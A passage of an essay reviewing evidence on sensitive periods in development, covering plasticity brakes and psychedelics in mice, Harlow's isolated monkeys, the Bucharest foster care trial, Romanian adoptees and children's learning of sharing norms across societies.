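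When Knudsen reviewed the subject in 2004, nobody had demonstrated what ends a sensitive period in any circuit. Many changes happened at about the time a period ended, but timing alone could not show which of them caused it to end. Stronger evidence came from experiments that removed a suspected brake on plasticity or stopped the brake from forming.

### Releasing the brakes

Perineuronal nets become more common in the visual cortex as the critical period ends. If experimenters remove the nets from adult animals, closing one eye can change the cortex again, according to *CDKL5 deficiency results in atypical subregion-specific expression of perineuronal nets*. Enzymes can dissolve the nets, but this only partly restores juvenile plasticity.

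In adolescent mice, Xin, Kaneko and colleagues deleted a gene that myelin-producing cells need to mature. Their paper, *Oligodendrocytes and myelin limit neuronal plasticity in visual cortex*, reports that when these mice were adults, briefly closing one eye significantly weakened the cortex's response to that eye, much as it does in adolescents. Inhibition in their cortex was also weaker than normal, so myelin may act partly through the inhibitory cells. Because the experiment prevented new myelin from forming and did not remove existing myelin, it is stronger evidence about how sensitive periods close than about whether they can be reopened.

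Drugs may also restore plasticity. *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that repeated doses of the anaesthetic ketamine do this in the visual cortex by acting on the extracellular matrix, the material between cells that also makes up the nets.

The usual test is to close an eye, so a positive result shows that bad experience can affect the adult brain again, but not that good experience can repair old damage. The cats whose relay cells recovered after experimenters silenced the stronger eye are better evidence of repair.

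Releasing a brake on plasticity can also put useful learning at risk. In the amygdala, a brain area involved in fear, perineuronal nets protect fear memories from erasure, according to *Developmental patterns of extracellular matrix molecules*. Removing the nets might make irrational fears easier to erase, but also sensible ones. The brain also uses energy to maintain the nets, as Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019) point out in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, so closure is an active process and not just the fading of a youthful ability.

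### How experience affects the timing

Experience, as well as age, affects when a sensitive period ends. According to Knudsen, kittens raised in total darkness keep their critical period much longer than kittens raised in the light with one or both eyes sewn shut. Even the blurred light that passes through a closed eyelid therefore seems to help end the period. Visual experience also affects how fast myelin-producing cells mature.

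A lack of normal sound can also prolong a sensitive period. Young songbirds that hear no song can memorise one much later than birds that have already learned an abnormal song. Frankenhuis and Walasek mention that constant white noise delays the development of the auditory cortex in rat pups. By contrast, imprinting can end quickly once a duckling has found something to follow.

But deprivation cannot keep a sensitive period open forever. Songbirds that never hear a song eventually lose the ability to learn a normal one, and sing abnormally as adults. Knudsen suggests that a deprived circuit becomes more excitable and starts to respond to weak, abnormal signals. If those signals continue, the circuit strengthens the connections that carry them, and the abnormal pattern becomes stable.

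### Mice kept alone after weaning

In 2012 Manabu Makinodan, Gabriel Corfas and colleagues looked for a critical period in social behaviour by keeping mice alone for two weeks, starting three weeks after birth. Medical Xpress' *Study shows how early social isolation impairs long-term cognitive function* (2012) reports that these mice developed thinner myelin in the prefrontal cortex, an area important for social behaviour, and had poorer working memory and social interaction. They did not recover when returned to other mice, whereas mice isolated at a later age remained normal.

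The researchers also removed a receptor from the myelin-producing cells of mice housed with others. These mice developed the same problems as isolated mice, which suggests that the cells need a signal that social experience normally provides. Thin myelin made the visual cortex more changeable, but in this study it accompanied poor social behaviour, so in isolated mice it looks more like unfinished development than a missing brake on plasticity.

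Later experiments weakened both parts of the claim that this was a critical period. *Adaptive myelination from fish to man* reports that isolation did harm in the fourth and fifth weeks of life but not after the sixth. It also describes another study in which eight weeks of isolation thinned prefrontal myelin in adult mice. *Analysis of the influences of social isolation on cognition* likewise reports lower levels of a myelin protein in the prefrontal cortex after two months of adult isolation. Adult mice therefore seem less vulnerable than young mice but not immune, like the older cats whose cortex changed only after a long eye closure.

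The failure to recover turned out to depend on which mice the isolated animals were later housed with. Makinodan, Ikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of the mode of re-socialization after juvenile social isolation*, point out that mice in the earlier work had been rehoused with others that had also been isolated. They repeated the two weeks of isolation, then housed some mice with three fellow isolates and others with three normally reared littermates for a month. The mice housed with fellow isolates still had thin myelin and avoided a strange mouse more than normal mice did. Those housed with normally reared littermates had normal myelin and social behaviour, although two measures of their prefrontal response to a stranger remained below normal. The researchers measured myelin in only three mice per group, but tested social behaviour in 12 to 16 per group.

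*Oligodendrocyte Egr2 Mediates the Beneficial Effect of Resocialization on the Social Ability* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in mice that were isolated for three weeks and then rehoused for four. In one test, two mice had to operate a pair of switches together to get water. Mice rehoused with normally reared companions cooperated better and fought less than mice that stayed alone, but mice rehoused with other isolated mice did not. Synapses improved with either kind of companion, but myelin recovered only with normally reared ones.

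Stress may explain part of the difference. Living with normally reared companions no longer helped when Zhang and colleagues injected those companions daily with a stress hormone. Living with isolated companions did help when the researchers gave those companions a drug that lowered the hormone.

These results suggest that mice have a sensitive period for early isolation, not a critical one, at least if suitable company follows soon. All the rehousing began when the mice were five or six weeks old, so the experiments do not show whether it would also work for mice isolated into adulthood.

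### Psychedelic drugs and social learning

Nardou and colleagues studied whether mice learn to like a place because they have had company there. They kept each mouse with its cage mates on one kind of bedding, then alone on another, for 24 hours each. Afterwards, the mouse could choose between the two for half an hour. Young mice tend to prefer the bedding they associate with company, but adults usually show no preference.

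In 2019 the group had found that MDMA, also known as ecstasy, restores this learning in adults. The 2023 study gave adult male mice a single dose of psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine and tested them two days later. With each drug, the mice learned to prefer the social bedding, whereas mice injected with salt water did not. Cocaine had no such effect in the earlier study. The learning remained possible for longer after drugs whose effects last longer in people:

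| Drug | Duration of effects in people | Latest test at which mice still learned | First later test without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 0.5–2 hours | 2 days | 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 3–6 hours | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| MDMA | 3–6 hours | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| LSD | 8–10 hours | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Ibogaine | 36–72 hours | 4 weeks | None reported |

The relationship is based on only five drugs and compares two species. The juvenile period is also rather indistinct, because age explained only about 11 percent of the variation in the mice's preferences in the data the group used to define the period.

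Psychedelics seem to restore the brain's ability to change without causing much change themselves. In slices of a reward area from mouse brains, the hormone oxytocin weakened certain signals between neurons if the mice had received psychedelics, but not if they had received cocaine or salt water. Psychedelics alone did not alter the strength of those signals. They also did not increase the mice's learning about cocaine rewards, so they did not improve all kinds of learning.

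Nardou and colleagues also found 65 genes whose activity differed between mice that could learn the social preference and mice that couldn't. Many of these genes help build or remodel the extracellular matrix, so the researchers propose that psychedelics reopen the period by breaking down some of this matrix, as the enzymes do in the visual cortex. This remains a hypothesis because they measured gene activity, not the breakdown itself. Their suggestion that psychedelics could be a "master key" to many critical periods is also still a hypothesis.

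The animal's social setting during treatment also matters. According to *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment*, MDMA reopened the period in mice given it in company but not in those given it alone.

Psychedelics have shown promise in people as treatments for depression, addiction and post-traumatic stress. *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* proposes that the drug makes the brain more plastic while the therapist helps the patient safely recall and change a traumatic memory. But a drug can relieve depression for other reasons, so these treatments do not show that a critical period has reopened. Researchers at the University of Hamburg note that recalling a learned fear can open a brief period in which it is easier to extinguish permanently, but that nobody knows whether these brief periods share a mechanism with the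 sensitive periods of development.

Learning to like a type of bedding is also far simpler than acquiring a value. Even if the drugs restored the same kind of learning in people, that would not show that they make honesty or cruelty easier to change.

### One surprise, early and late

Evolutionary biologists have asked why sensitive periods exist. In the models that Frankenhuis and Walasek review, a young animal starts with an inherited estimate, or prior, of what its environment is like and updates it with each clue. As the estimate becomes more certain, each new clue changes it less, so plasticity falls even if nothing in the brain blocks learning.

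The following example uses the set-up of these models with numbers chosen for illustration. The world is either safe or dangerous, with equal probability at the start, and each clue is right 75 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a sign of safety multiplies the odds that the world is safe by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and a sign of danger divides them by 3:

new odds of safety = old odds × 3 (or ÷ 3)

After one sign of safety, the odds that the world is safe are 3 to 1, so the animal's estimate is 75 percent. A sign of danger then lowers it by 25 percentage points, to 50 percent. After five signs of safety, the odds are 243 to 1 and the estimate is 99.6 percent. The same sign of danger then lowers it by less than one point, to 98.8 percent.

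However, the order of the clues does not affect the final estimate. The animal would also have ended at 98.8 percent if the sign of danger had come before the five signs of safety. Five signs of danger would bring a 99.6 percent estimate back to 50 percent at any age. A perfect Bayesian learner's estimate thus becomes harder to change, but its first experiences count no more than later ones, and enough later evidence can always correct what it learned from them.

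Early evidence gains a lasting advantage over later evidence if an animal has to act on it. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes a model by Frankenhuis and Panchanathan in which an animal can, at each step, either look for another clue or develop its body to suit one kind of world, for example by growing heavy armour. It does best to gather clues first and then specialise. An animal misled by its first few clues might later learn the truth but have too little time left to develop the right body.

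The result changes if the world itself can change. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022), in *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, modelled a world that could switch between two states at every step. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a switch between clues. Old evidence then goes out of date, and a late surprise matters almost as much as an early one:

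| Estimate that the world is safe, before and after a sign of danger | After one sign of safety | After five signs of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Stable world | 75% → 50% | 99.6% → 98.8% |
| Changing world | 75% → 43.8% | 94.5% → 66.5% |

In simulations of development, animals in changing environments never lost all the plasticity they started with, and were often most sensitive towards the end of development, when clues best predicted adult life. Ignoring experience from the start was the best strategy in some conditions, such as when one state of the environment was more common and the clues were unreliable. If human social life has been changeable enough over evolutionary time, we would expect social traits to have sensitive periods but not critical periods. The simulations can't show how adults would respond to new experience, though, because they assume that development stops at maturity.

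Some experimental evidence supports the role of prior estimates. Frankenhuis and Walasek describe fruit-fly larvae that differed in how much they liked a fruity smell. After unpleasant training with the smell, larvae that had liked it changed their behaviour more than those that had disliked it, as the models predict. But larvae that already avoided the smell may simply have had less room to change.

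Frankenhuis and Walasek also suggest that children with very consistent experiences may lose plasticity earlier, though they knew of no test of this in people. They speculate that moving to a new school or neighbourhood may temporarily raise plasticity.

### Brakes and accumulated learning

A sensitive period could therefore end because brakes on plasticity develop or because earlier learning has made the existing pattern hard to change. Knudsen compares the second case to a ball in a valley that experience deepens, so that moving the ball out takes more and more effort. In circuits that can hold several patterns, early experience can create more than one valley. For example, barn owls that learned two maps of sound when young could switch between them as adults.

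Physical brakes on plasticity and accumulated learning both seem to be at work in the visual cortex. Learning alone can't easily explain why dissolving the nets restores plasticity without giving the animal new evidence, or why sensitive periods eventually end in animals deprived of the relevant experience. Yet imprinting ends rapidly after the right experience, which shows that learning can contribute. Knudsen notes that strong activity in a circuit may trigger many of the suspected brakes, so they could be the physical means by which a brain becomes less responsive as evidence builds up.

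The two explanations predict different results for correction. If brakes hold an early value in place, releasing them should make the value easier to change, but new experience would determine how it changes. A drug that releases the brakes would correct nothing without that experience, and bad company during the open period could make the value worse. If the value persists because a person has a great deal of evidence for it, there may be no brake to release. Correction would then require enough contrary evidence, or a convincing reason to think the old evidence no longer applies.

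In artificial networks, a low learning rate is the closest equivalent of a brake on plasticity, since raising it allows change without determining its direction. The Bayesian account is more like crowding out, which enough contradicting data can correct.

An experiment on mice could separate the effect of a psychedelic from the effect of later companions. Researchers could isolate young mice until adulthood, then give half of them the drug. They could house some mice from each half with normally reared companions and the rest with other isolates. If brakes on plasticity were the main obstacle to recovery, mice that received both the drug and normal companions should recover best. If normal companions helped and the drug made no difference, the main obstacle would be a lack of suitable experience.

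## Early social deprivation and what later care repairs

Isolated mice recovered when they later lived with normally reared companions, but not when they lived with other isolates. Psychologists had seen something similar in monkeys more than forty years earlier, after several other treatments had failed. The best evidence on children comes from the Bucharest trial of foster care and from studies of Romanian children adopted by British families.

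### Monkeys raised alone

At the University of Wisconsin, Harry Harlow and colleagues kept infant rhesus monkeys in total isolation for at least the first six months of life. Afterwards the monkeys huddled, rocked and clasped themselves. They rarely started or returned play or grooming, and as adults their sexual, aggressive and maternal behavior was abnormal. According to *Monkey Psychiatrists*, most efforts to reverse these effects had failed.

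*Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes several of the failures. In one experiment, isolated monkeys spent time each day in a playroom with normal monkeys of the same age, which often attacked them. After eight months the isolated monkeys still explored and played much less than the normal ones, though they had begun to play a little with each other. Monkeys isolated for a full year did not improve that much.

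Four other isolates received a heated, cloth-covered dummy to cling to. They soon became calmer, and they began to play almost immediately after the researchers housed them in pairs. But their play was clumsy and had improved little six months later.

Some female monkeys that had grown up in isolation later had babies. Most ignored or abused their first baby, and several killed it. The surviving babies kept trying to cling, and some mothers eventually accepted this contact. From the fourth month, these mothers punished their babies less than normal mothers do, and they cared adequately for their later babies. Their sexual behaviour remained abnormal, so an adult monkey could recover one social ability without recovering another.

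Harlow and Suomi concluded that none of these companions had given an isolate everything it needed. Monkeys of the same age could play but were aggressive, while dummies and babies offered safe contact but little else. A normal monkey aged three or four months would cling instead of attacking, and its play would become more complex as it grew.

They tested this idea on four males that had spent six months in isolation. Each met a "therapist", a normally developing female three months younger, for two hours a day, three days a week, and later joined groups of four in a playroom. At first the isolates huddled in a corner while the therapists came over and clung to them. Within a week in the cages the isolates were clinging back, and within two weeks they were playing. After six months they rocked no more than the therapists did. By the age of one the isolates explored, moved about and played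 almost as much as the therapists. They also played in the rough style typical of males, which they could not have copied from females.

The researchers treated only four monkeys and had no untreated isolates alongside them. They tested the isolates only with their therapist monkeys and only up to the age of about one, so the results do not show how the animals would have behaved as adults among strangers. But earlier isolates had done so badly that spontaneous recovery is unlikely to explain their improvement.

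Before this experiment, a researcher could reasonably have called the damage irreversible, because no treatment tried so far had reversed it. As with the caged barn owls, that did not show that no treatment could. There may still be an age after which therapists can no longer help, but Harlow and Suomi did not look for one.

### A trial of foster care

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001, in institutions where one caregiver looked after about twelve children. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that 18.9 percent of the institutionalised children had a secure attachment at the start, compared with 74 percent of children living with families in the city. A securely attached child seeks comfort from a familiar adult and calms down when comforted. Almost two thirds of the institutionalised children had a disorganised attachment, meaning they had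 no consistent way of seeking comfort.

The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 who had serious medical conditions. They drew slips of paper from a hat to assign half of the other 136 to foster care and half to care as usual. Bucharest had very little foster care at the time, so the project recruited 56 families, had social workers support them regularly, and encouraged the foster parents to commit emotionally to the child. The children were between 7 and 33 months old when they moved into foster care, with an average age of 23 months.

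Child protection authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and the project kept no child in an institution for the sake of the study. By age 18, all but 13 of the children assigned to usual care had moved to families, and more than half of the foster group had left their original foster family. The main analyses still compare the children by original assignment, which preserves the benefit of randomisation but probably understates how much a stable foster family can help.

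*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King et al., 2023) pooled 7,088 measurements of 130 of the children, taken between ages 30 months and 18 years. It reports differences between the fostered children and those in usual care in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A difference of 0.4 puts the average fostered child ahead of about two thirds of the children in usual care.

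The symptoms fell into five groups. Children with reactive attachment disorder rarely seek or accept comfort from anyone, while those with disinhibited social engagement are too familiar with strangers. Internalising problems include anxiety and low mood, and externalising problems include aggression and defiance. The fifth group is attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which the researchers counted separately. In the table, a positive number means the foster group did better.

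| Outcome | Effect of assignment to foster care | 95% interval | Did children placed earlier do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive attachment symptoms | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.81 | Only in early childhood |
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 | Yes |
| Disinhibited social engagement | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.56 | Only in early childhood |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 | No clear difference |
| Internalising problems | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.42 | Only in early childhood |
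| Externalising problems | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.32 | Only in early childhood |
| Brain activity (alpha waves) | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 | Yes |
| ADHD symptoms | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 | Only in early childhood |

The last column has one answer for all five kinds of symptom because King and colleagues found no sign that the pattern differed between them.

Foster care helped most with accepting comfort and hardly at all with attention. Most of the benefits were about as large in adolescence as in early childhood, but the effect on reactive attachment symptoms shrank, though it did not disappear, and the effect on externalising problems appeared only in adolescence. Caregivers supplied most of the symptom ratings and knew where the child was living, so foster parents may have rated their children more favourably than institution staff did. IQ tests are less open to this bias.

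The recovery in IQ was incomplete. *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence* (Humphreys, Miron and colleagues, 2018) reports that at age 12 the usual-care group averaged 70, the foster group 79, and children from Bucharest who had never lived in an institution 98. Foster care had closed about a third of the gap between the first and last groups.

### Whether age at placement mattered

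The effects of foster care in the table come from random assignment, but age at placement was not randomly assigned. Children placed later had also spent longer in an institution, so the findings about age cannot separate the effects of the two.

The benefit of earlier placement also faded. For IQ, growth and brain activity combined, the association with age at placement fell from 0.23 at 42 months to 0.18 at eight years and 0.09 at sixteen, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. For symptoms, the association had disappeared by age eight. If a critical period had ended while these children were still waiting for a family, the benefit of earlier placement should have lasted. However, King and colleagues warn against concluding that early placement is unimportant, because every child in the foster group had moved before age three.

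The results for brain activity show why associations with age need caution. Children who moved to foster care earlier had more alpha activity, which researchers regard as a sign of healthier development, but assignment to foster care had no detectable effect on it. Perhaps only the youngest children benefited, too few to produce a clear difference in the average. Or the children who moved earlier may have differed from the others for reasons unrelated to their new families.

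Several papers from the project place a turning point somewhere between 18 and 24 months. Humphreys and colleagues tested cut-offs of 20 and 24 months when the children were 12. They counted a child as functioning well if the child met a set standard in at least six of seven areas, including school, health and relationships. Of the 14 children placed by 20 months, 11 were functioning well (79 percent), compared with 16 of the 35 placed later (46 percent). The difference was smaller with a cut-off of 24 months and was not statistically significant. The difference at 20 months would also have lost significance if one fewer of the early-placed children had done well.

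Staying in one family became more important as the children grew older. By adolescence, those still with their original foster family scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity than those who had left, and they had fewer symptoms. The two groups had been similar at the start of the trial, but difficult children may be more likely to lose a placement, so leaving the family may not have caused all of the difference.

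The random assignment offers some indirect evidence about timing. Most of the usual-care group eventually joined families, so the trial came to compare early, well-supported foster care with later and more varied placements. The later placements did not close the gap between the two groups. A sensitive period would explain this, but so would the longer time in institutions or the weaker support that later families received.

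### Stress, friendship and callousness

At age 12, the children also took a stress test in which they gave a speech and did arithmetic in front of evaluators. Random assignment to foster care affected the size of their response in cortisol, a stress hormone. Among the children who had lived in institutions, those who functioned well had a larger rise in blood pressure, which is the more typical response. Their cortisol response was not clearly different, so Humphreys and colleagues suggest that cortisol may be a better indicator of a child's past exposure to stress than of how the child is doing now.

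Caregivers rated the children's social skills by how often they behaved helpfully and considerately towards their peers. The standard was met by 46 percent of children in usual care, 70 percent in foster care and 84 percent of the comparison group, who had never lived in an institution. For impairment caused by mental health symptoms, the two randomised groups met the standard at almost the same rate, 52 and 50 percent, far below the comparison group's 92 percent. Across all seven areas, 23 percent of the usual-care group functioned well, compared with 56 percent of the foster group and 82 percent of the comparison group.

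Callous-unemotional traits are probably the closest thing to values that the project measured. Children with these traits show little guilt or concern for other people's suffering, and some later develop psychopathy. Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed 95 of the randomised children just before they turned 13. Children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits than children who had not. Assignment to foster care significantly reduced the traits in boys.

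The researchers then looked for the part of foster care that made the difference, and found that caregivers' responsiveness to a boy's distress accounted for some of the effect, while their warmth did not. Children plausibly learn to care about others' distress when somebody cares about theirs, but the researchers did not assign caregivers to be responsive or warm, so this part of the evidence is correlational. The benefit for boys also comes from a subgroup of fewer than a hundred children, and another trial would have to replicate it before anyone could rely on it.

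Outside this trial the evidence is weaker. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reviews studies of young people in foster or institutional care and finds higher average levels of callous and unemotional traits. Most of the studies did not measure these traits before the children entered care, so they cannot show whether care, earlier neglect or something else was responsible.

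The project has followed its participants into adulthood. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports a benefit at 16. But in *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026) found that at 22 the foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the group assigned to usual care. The researchers had expected the foster group to be healthier. They suggest that undernourished children who move to a family may grow rapidly to catch up and then keep gaining weight. Because this comparison is also randomised, it is good evidence that a treatment can repair some effects of deprivation while increasing another risk.

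### Romanian children adopted in Britain

The English and Romanian Adoptees study did not assign children at random, but its children experienced a more extreme change of environment. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) followed 165 children who left Romania in the early 1990s, most of them from institutions with too little food, very poor hygiene and hardly any personal attention. They arrived in Britain aged between two weeks and 43 months and joined mostly well-off, stable families. Only one adoption broke down. The comparison group was 52 children born and adopted within Britain.

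The researchers assessed the children at 6, 11 and 15 years and again in their early twenties. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees on most measures at every age. However, 21 of the 67 children in this group had come straight from their own homes, so their results don't show recovery from institutional care.

The 98 children who had spent more than six months in an institution did much worse, and their problems followed three different courses:

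| Problem | Age 6 | Early twenties |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms resembling autism | More common than in British adoptees | Still more common |
| Too much familiarity with strangers | More common | Still more common |
| Inattention and overactivity | More common | Still more common |
| IQ below 80 | Much more common | No clear difference |
| Emotional problems | No clear difference | Three to four times as common |

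In early adulthood, 36 percent of this group were unemployed, compared with 10 percent of the adoptees with less deprivation and 14 percent of the British adoptees. Between the ages of 15 and 23, 43 percent had used mental health services, compared with 23 and 10 percent of the other two groups, respectively.

Because emotional problems rose late, an assessment at age six would have missed one of the main effects of deprivation. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues offer two explanations. Years of difficulty with attention and relationships may have worn these young people down, or early deprivation may have made their stress systems oversensitive, which showed only when they faced the demands of adult life. If the first explanation is right, help with the earlier problems might prevent the later ones.

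The improvement in IQ came surprisingly late. At 15, low IQ was still much more common among those with longer deprivation than among those with less. But the recovery may have been smaller than the table suggests. The adult assessment used two subtests, whereas the assessments at 11 and 15 used four, and about a quarter of the group had dropped out. The number of people with an IQ below 80 can also return to normal while the average stays low. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* cites brain scans of the adult adoptees in which differences in brain structure partly explained both lower IQ and more ADHD symptoms.

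Another scanning study, *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation*, compared 59 of the Romanian adoptees with 20 British adoptees. The Romanian adoptees had less white matter, the tissue that contains the brain's long-distance connections, but its fine structure seemed normal. White matter is rich in myelin, which was thinner in isolated mice, but having less white matter does not mean that the myelin around each fibre is thinner.

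More than six months in a very bad institution did not always cause lasting harm. Of the 72 people in the longer-deprivation group who took part as adults, 15 had been free of problems at every assessment, and 18 had had at least one problem every time. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues suspect that genetic differences help explain why some did well.

### How far to trust the six-month line

In most adoption studies, families or staff may choose the healthiest children first, so those who wait longer would have done worse anyway. This selection is less of a problem with the Romanian children. *Do natural experiments have an important future* points out that they entered the institutions very early and that almost none left until the Romanian government fell in 1989. A child's age then largely determined how long they had spent there.

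Smoking, alcohol or stress during pregnancy might have harmed some of the children, and the researchers knew little about the pregnancies. But children with more and less than six months of deprivation did not differ significantly in birthweight or in the few genetic risk markers that the team checked, and adjusting for birthweight and sex did not change the results. Many children died of infections in the institutions, so those who survived the longest stays may have been hardier, in which case the study would understate the harm.

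The study cannot show which part of deprivation caused the damage, because the children went without food, stimulation and a steady caregiver all at once. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin add that losing a caregiver is also a severe stress for a young child, and that stress can itself shift the timing of sensitive periods. The effects of missing care are therefore hard to separate from the effects of stress.

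The study also can't separate the effects of age from those of the length of deprivation. Risk rose suddenly between six and twelve months of deprivation. Among children adopted after six months, those who had waited more than two years did not do significantly worse at age 11 than those who had waited less. This looks more like a threshold than damage that builds up steadily, but the threshold could be an age or a length of deprivation.

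In the Bucharest trial, foster care improved children's IQ, attachment and behaviour towards peers, even though every child in the foster group was older than six months when they moved. Substantial repair is therefore possible well after six months, although full recovery may become unlikely after that age.

The two studies agree more closely on which functions recover. Foster care in Bucharest had no detectable effect on ADHD symptoms, and inattention persisted into adulthood among the Romanian adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution. Excessive familiarity with strangers was also hard to reduce in both studies. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* notes that in Bucharest it declined more slowly than withdrawn behaviour, and more in children placed earlier. However, a more recent study found that both kinds of symptom tend to decrease after children join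 a family. IQ improved in both groups, though the Bucharest children remained well below average.

### Help beyond a good family

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues conclude that the lasting problems "seem insusceptible to years of nurturance and support" in adoptive families. The monkey experiments suggest limiting this conclusion to the kind of care those families gave. Isolated monkeys benefited little from the company of normal monkeys their own age, but a great deal from companions chosen to suit their particular difficulty. Some effects of deprivation in children may likewise need treatment other than a loving family, or in addition to one.

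*Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026), a later analysis of the same adoptees, offers some support. Adoptees who received psychological treatment or special educational support in childhood improved more over time in symptoms of autism and ADHD, in behaviour with strangers and in IQ, even after the researchers adjusted for how long each child had spent in deprivation.

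Children were not assigned this help at random. Those with the worst symptoms are the most likely to receive it and also have the most room to improve, and parents who obtain it may support their child in other ways. A trial could settle whether the help causes improvement by randomly offering treatment to adopted children who still have problems several years after joining a family. If the treated children improved, that would show the damage had outlasted ordinary family care but was not permanent.

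### Capacities and priorities

These studies mostly measure capacities, such as the ability to pay attention, accept comfort or judge how close to stand to a stranger. People can have the same values but differ in their capacity to act on them. A man who has trouble reading faces may hurt other people even though he cares a great deal about their feelings. Experimenters who judged his values only by his conduct would conclude that he was callous.

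A child may score highly on callous-unemotional traits because he does not notice others' distress, because he notices it and feels nothing, or because he thinks it unimportant. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous-unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, studied these traits in the British sample at about age 15. Parents rated 22 of 120 young people as having high levels, but only three of the 22 had conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of aggression, lying or serious rule-breaking. By the young people's own account, 25 had high levels, and one of them had the disorder.

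Callous traits did not usually lead to serious misconduct in these families. Kumsta and colleagues found no significant association between the traits and conduct disorder, but only seven of the 120 had the disorder, too few to rule out a moderate link. They suggest that a protective home may have kept the traits from leading to bad behaviour. Time spent in an institution did not differ significantly between those with high and low levels of the traits (p = 0.08), although a larger sample might have shown a difference.

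The study's ratings of dishonesty, fighting and defiance point in the same direction but are no more conclusive. When the adoptees were young adults, their parents reported more of these problems in the group with longer deprivation than among British adoptees, but the adoptees' own reports showed no difference. Either the parents noticed something that their children did not admit, or years of other difficulties had affected how the parents saw them.

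If early deprivation mainly damages capacities, correcting its effects should resemble teaching a skill more than changing someone's mind. Good arguments and examples might change what a person believes about kindness without helping them recognise distress. Recovery should also differ between capacities, as it did in the monkeys that learned to care for their babies but not to mate normally. In image classifiers, the nearest equivalent is early training on blurred images, which left useful features unlearned. Early training on wrong labels is less similar because later training easily replaced what the classifiers had learned from them.

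Researchers could test this in adults who spent different lengths of time in institutions as children. They would measure how well each person recognises distress, how much they value kindness, and whether they help a stranger when doing so requires a sacrifice. If longer deprivation affected recognition and helping but not how much people value kindness, it would have damaged their capacities. If it also made people value kindness less, it would have affected their values too.

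Even that result would be weak evidence about a child who learned bad values from attentive parents. Children in the institutions lacked care, but nobody set out to teach them that cruelty was good. A child brought up to admire cruelty may have normal attention, secure attachments and a good understanding of what other people feel, and neither Romanian study shows how easily such a child could change.

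## When human values form and how far they change afterwards

The Romanian studies followed children who had missed out on care. To test whether the content of values has a sensitive period, researchers need people who had adequate care but learned different norms, or who learned one set of norms and then had to live with another. They have studied such people in villages and cities on several continents, among immigrants to North America, among American voters and in Germany after reunification. Most of this evidence puts the influential years for values between middle childhood and early adulthood, much later than the sensitive periods for sight or attachment.

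### Sharing in middle childhood

Young children share about equally often in very different societies. *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 in Los Angeles, on a Fijian island, and among the Aka of central Africa, the Himba of Namibia, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Martu of Australia. In one game, a child could take two pieces of food and leave another child with nothing, or take one piece and give the other child one. In a second game, the child received one piece either way and only decided whether the other child got one too.

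When sharing meant giving something up, children in all six societies became less generous as they approached middle childhood, which begins at about six. After that, children began to behave more like the adults around them, and the societies diverged. When children could share without giving anything up, generosity rose with age similarly in all six. Local norms therefore seem to matter most when following them requires a sacrifice. Some of the groups were small, with only 22 Martu and 35 Aka children, so the average pattern is more reliable than the pattern in any one society.

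Children may know a norm for years before they act on it. House, Silk and colleagues cite a study in which American three- and four-year-olds said that everyone should divide things equally, but did not do so themselves until they were seven or eight.

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, measured the norms directly. It gave the costly choice to 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies, this time with an anonymous partner. Before choosing, each participant watched a video of a local adult discussing the two options. All the adult participants and some of the children heard that both options were acceptable. In six societies, other children heard either that sharing was right and keeping everything was wrong, or the reverse.

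Adults shared more often if they thought sharing was right, and also if other people in their society thought so. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and did so with statistical reliability from about ten. The video praising generosity roughly quadrupled the odds that a child would share, and the one praising selfishness cut them by almost two thirds. The effect of the video praising generosity became reliable at age six or seven and grew modestly with age, although children in Berlin and Phoenix already responded to the videos at age four. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, a 2020 study of 603 children in six societies, found that children also began to punish other people's selfishness in middle childhood.

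These experiments show when children begin to follow local norms, but not when those norms become hard to replace. A child who shares right after watching a video may only be doing what an adult seems to want. The researchers also compared different children at each age instead of following the same children as they grew up.

Studies of war come closer to testing for a sensitive period because people live through war at different ages. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues cite research in which children who had lived through civil war between the ages of 7 and 12 later shared much more equally, an effect that seemed to last for life, while those exposed between 3 and 6 did not. A sensitive period that closed in infancy would produce the opposite pattern.

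### Moving to a new culture

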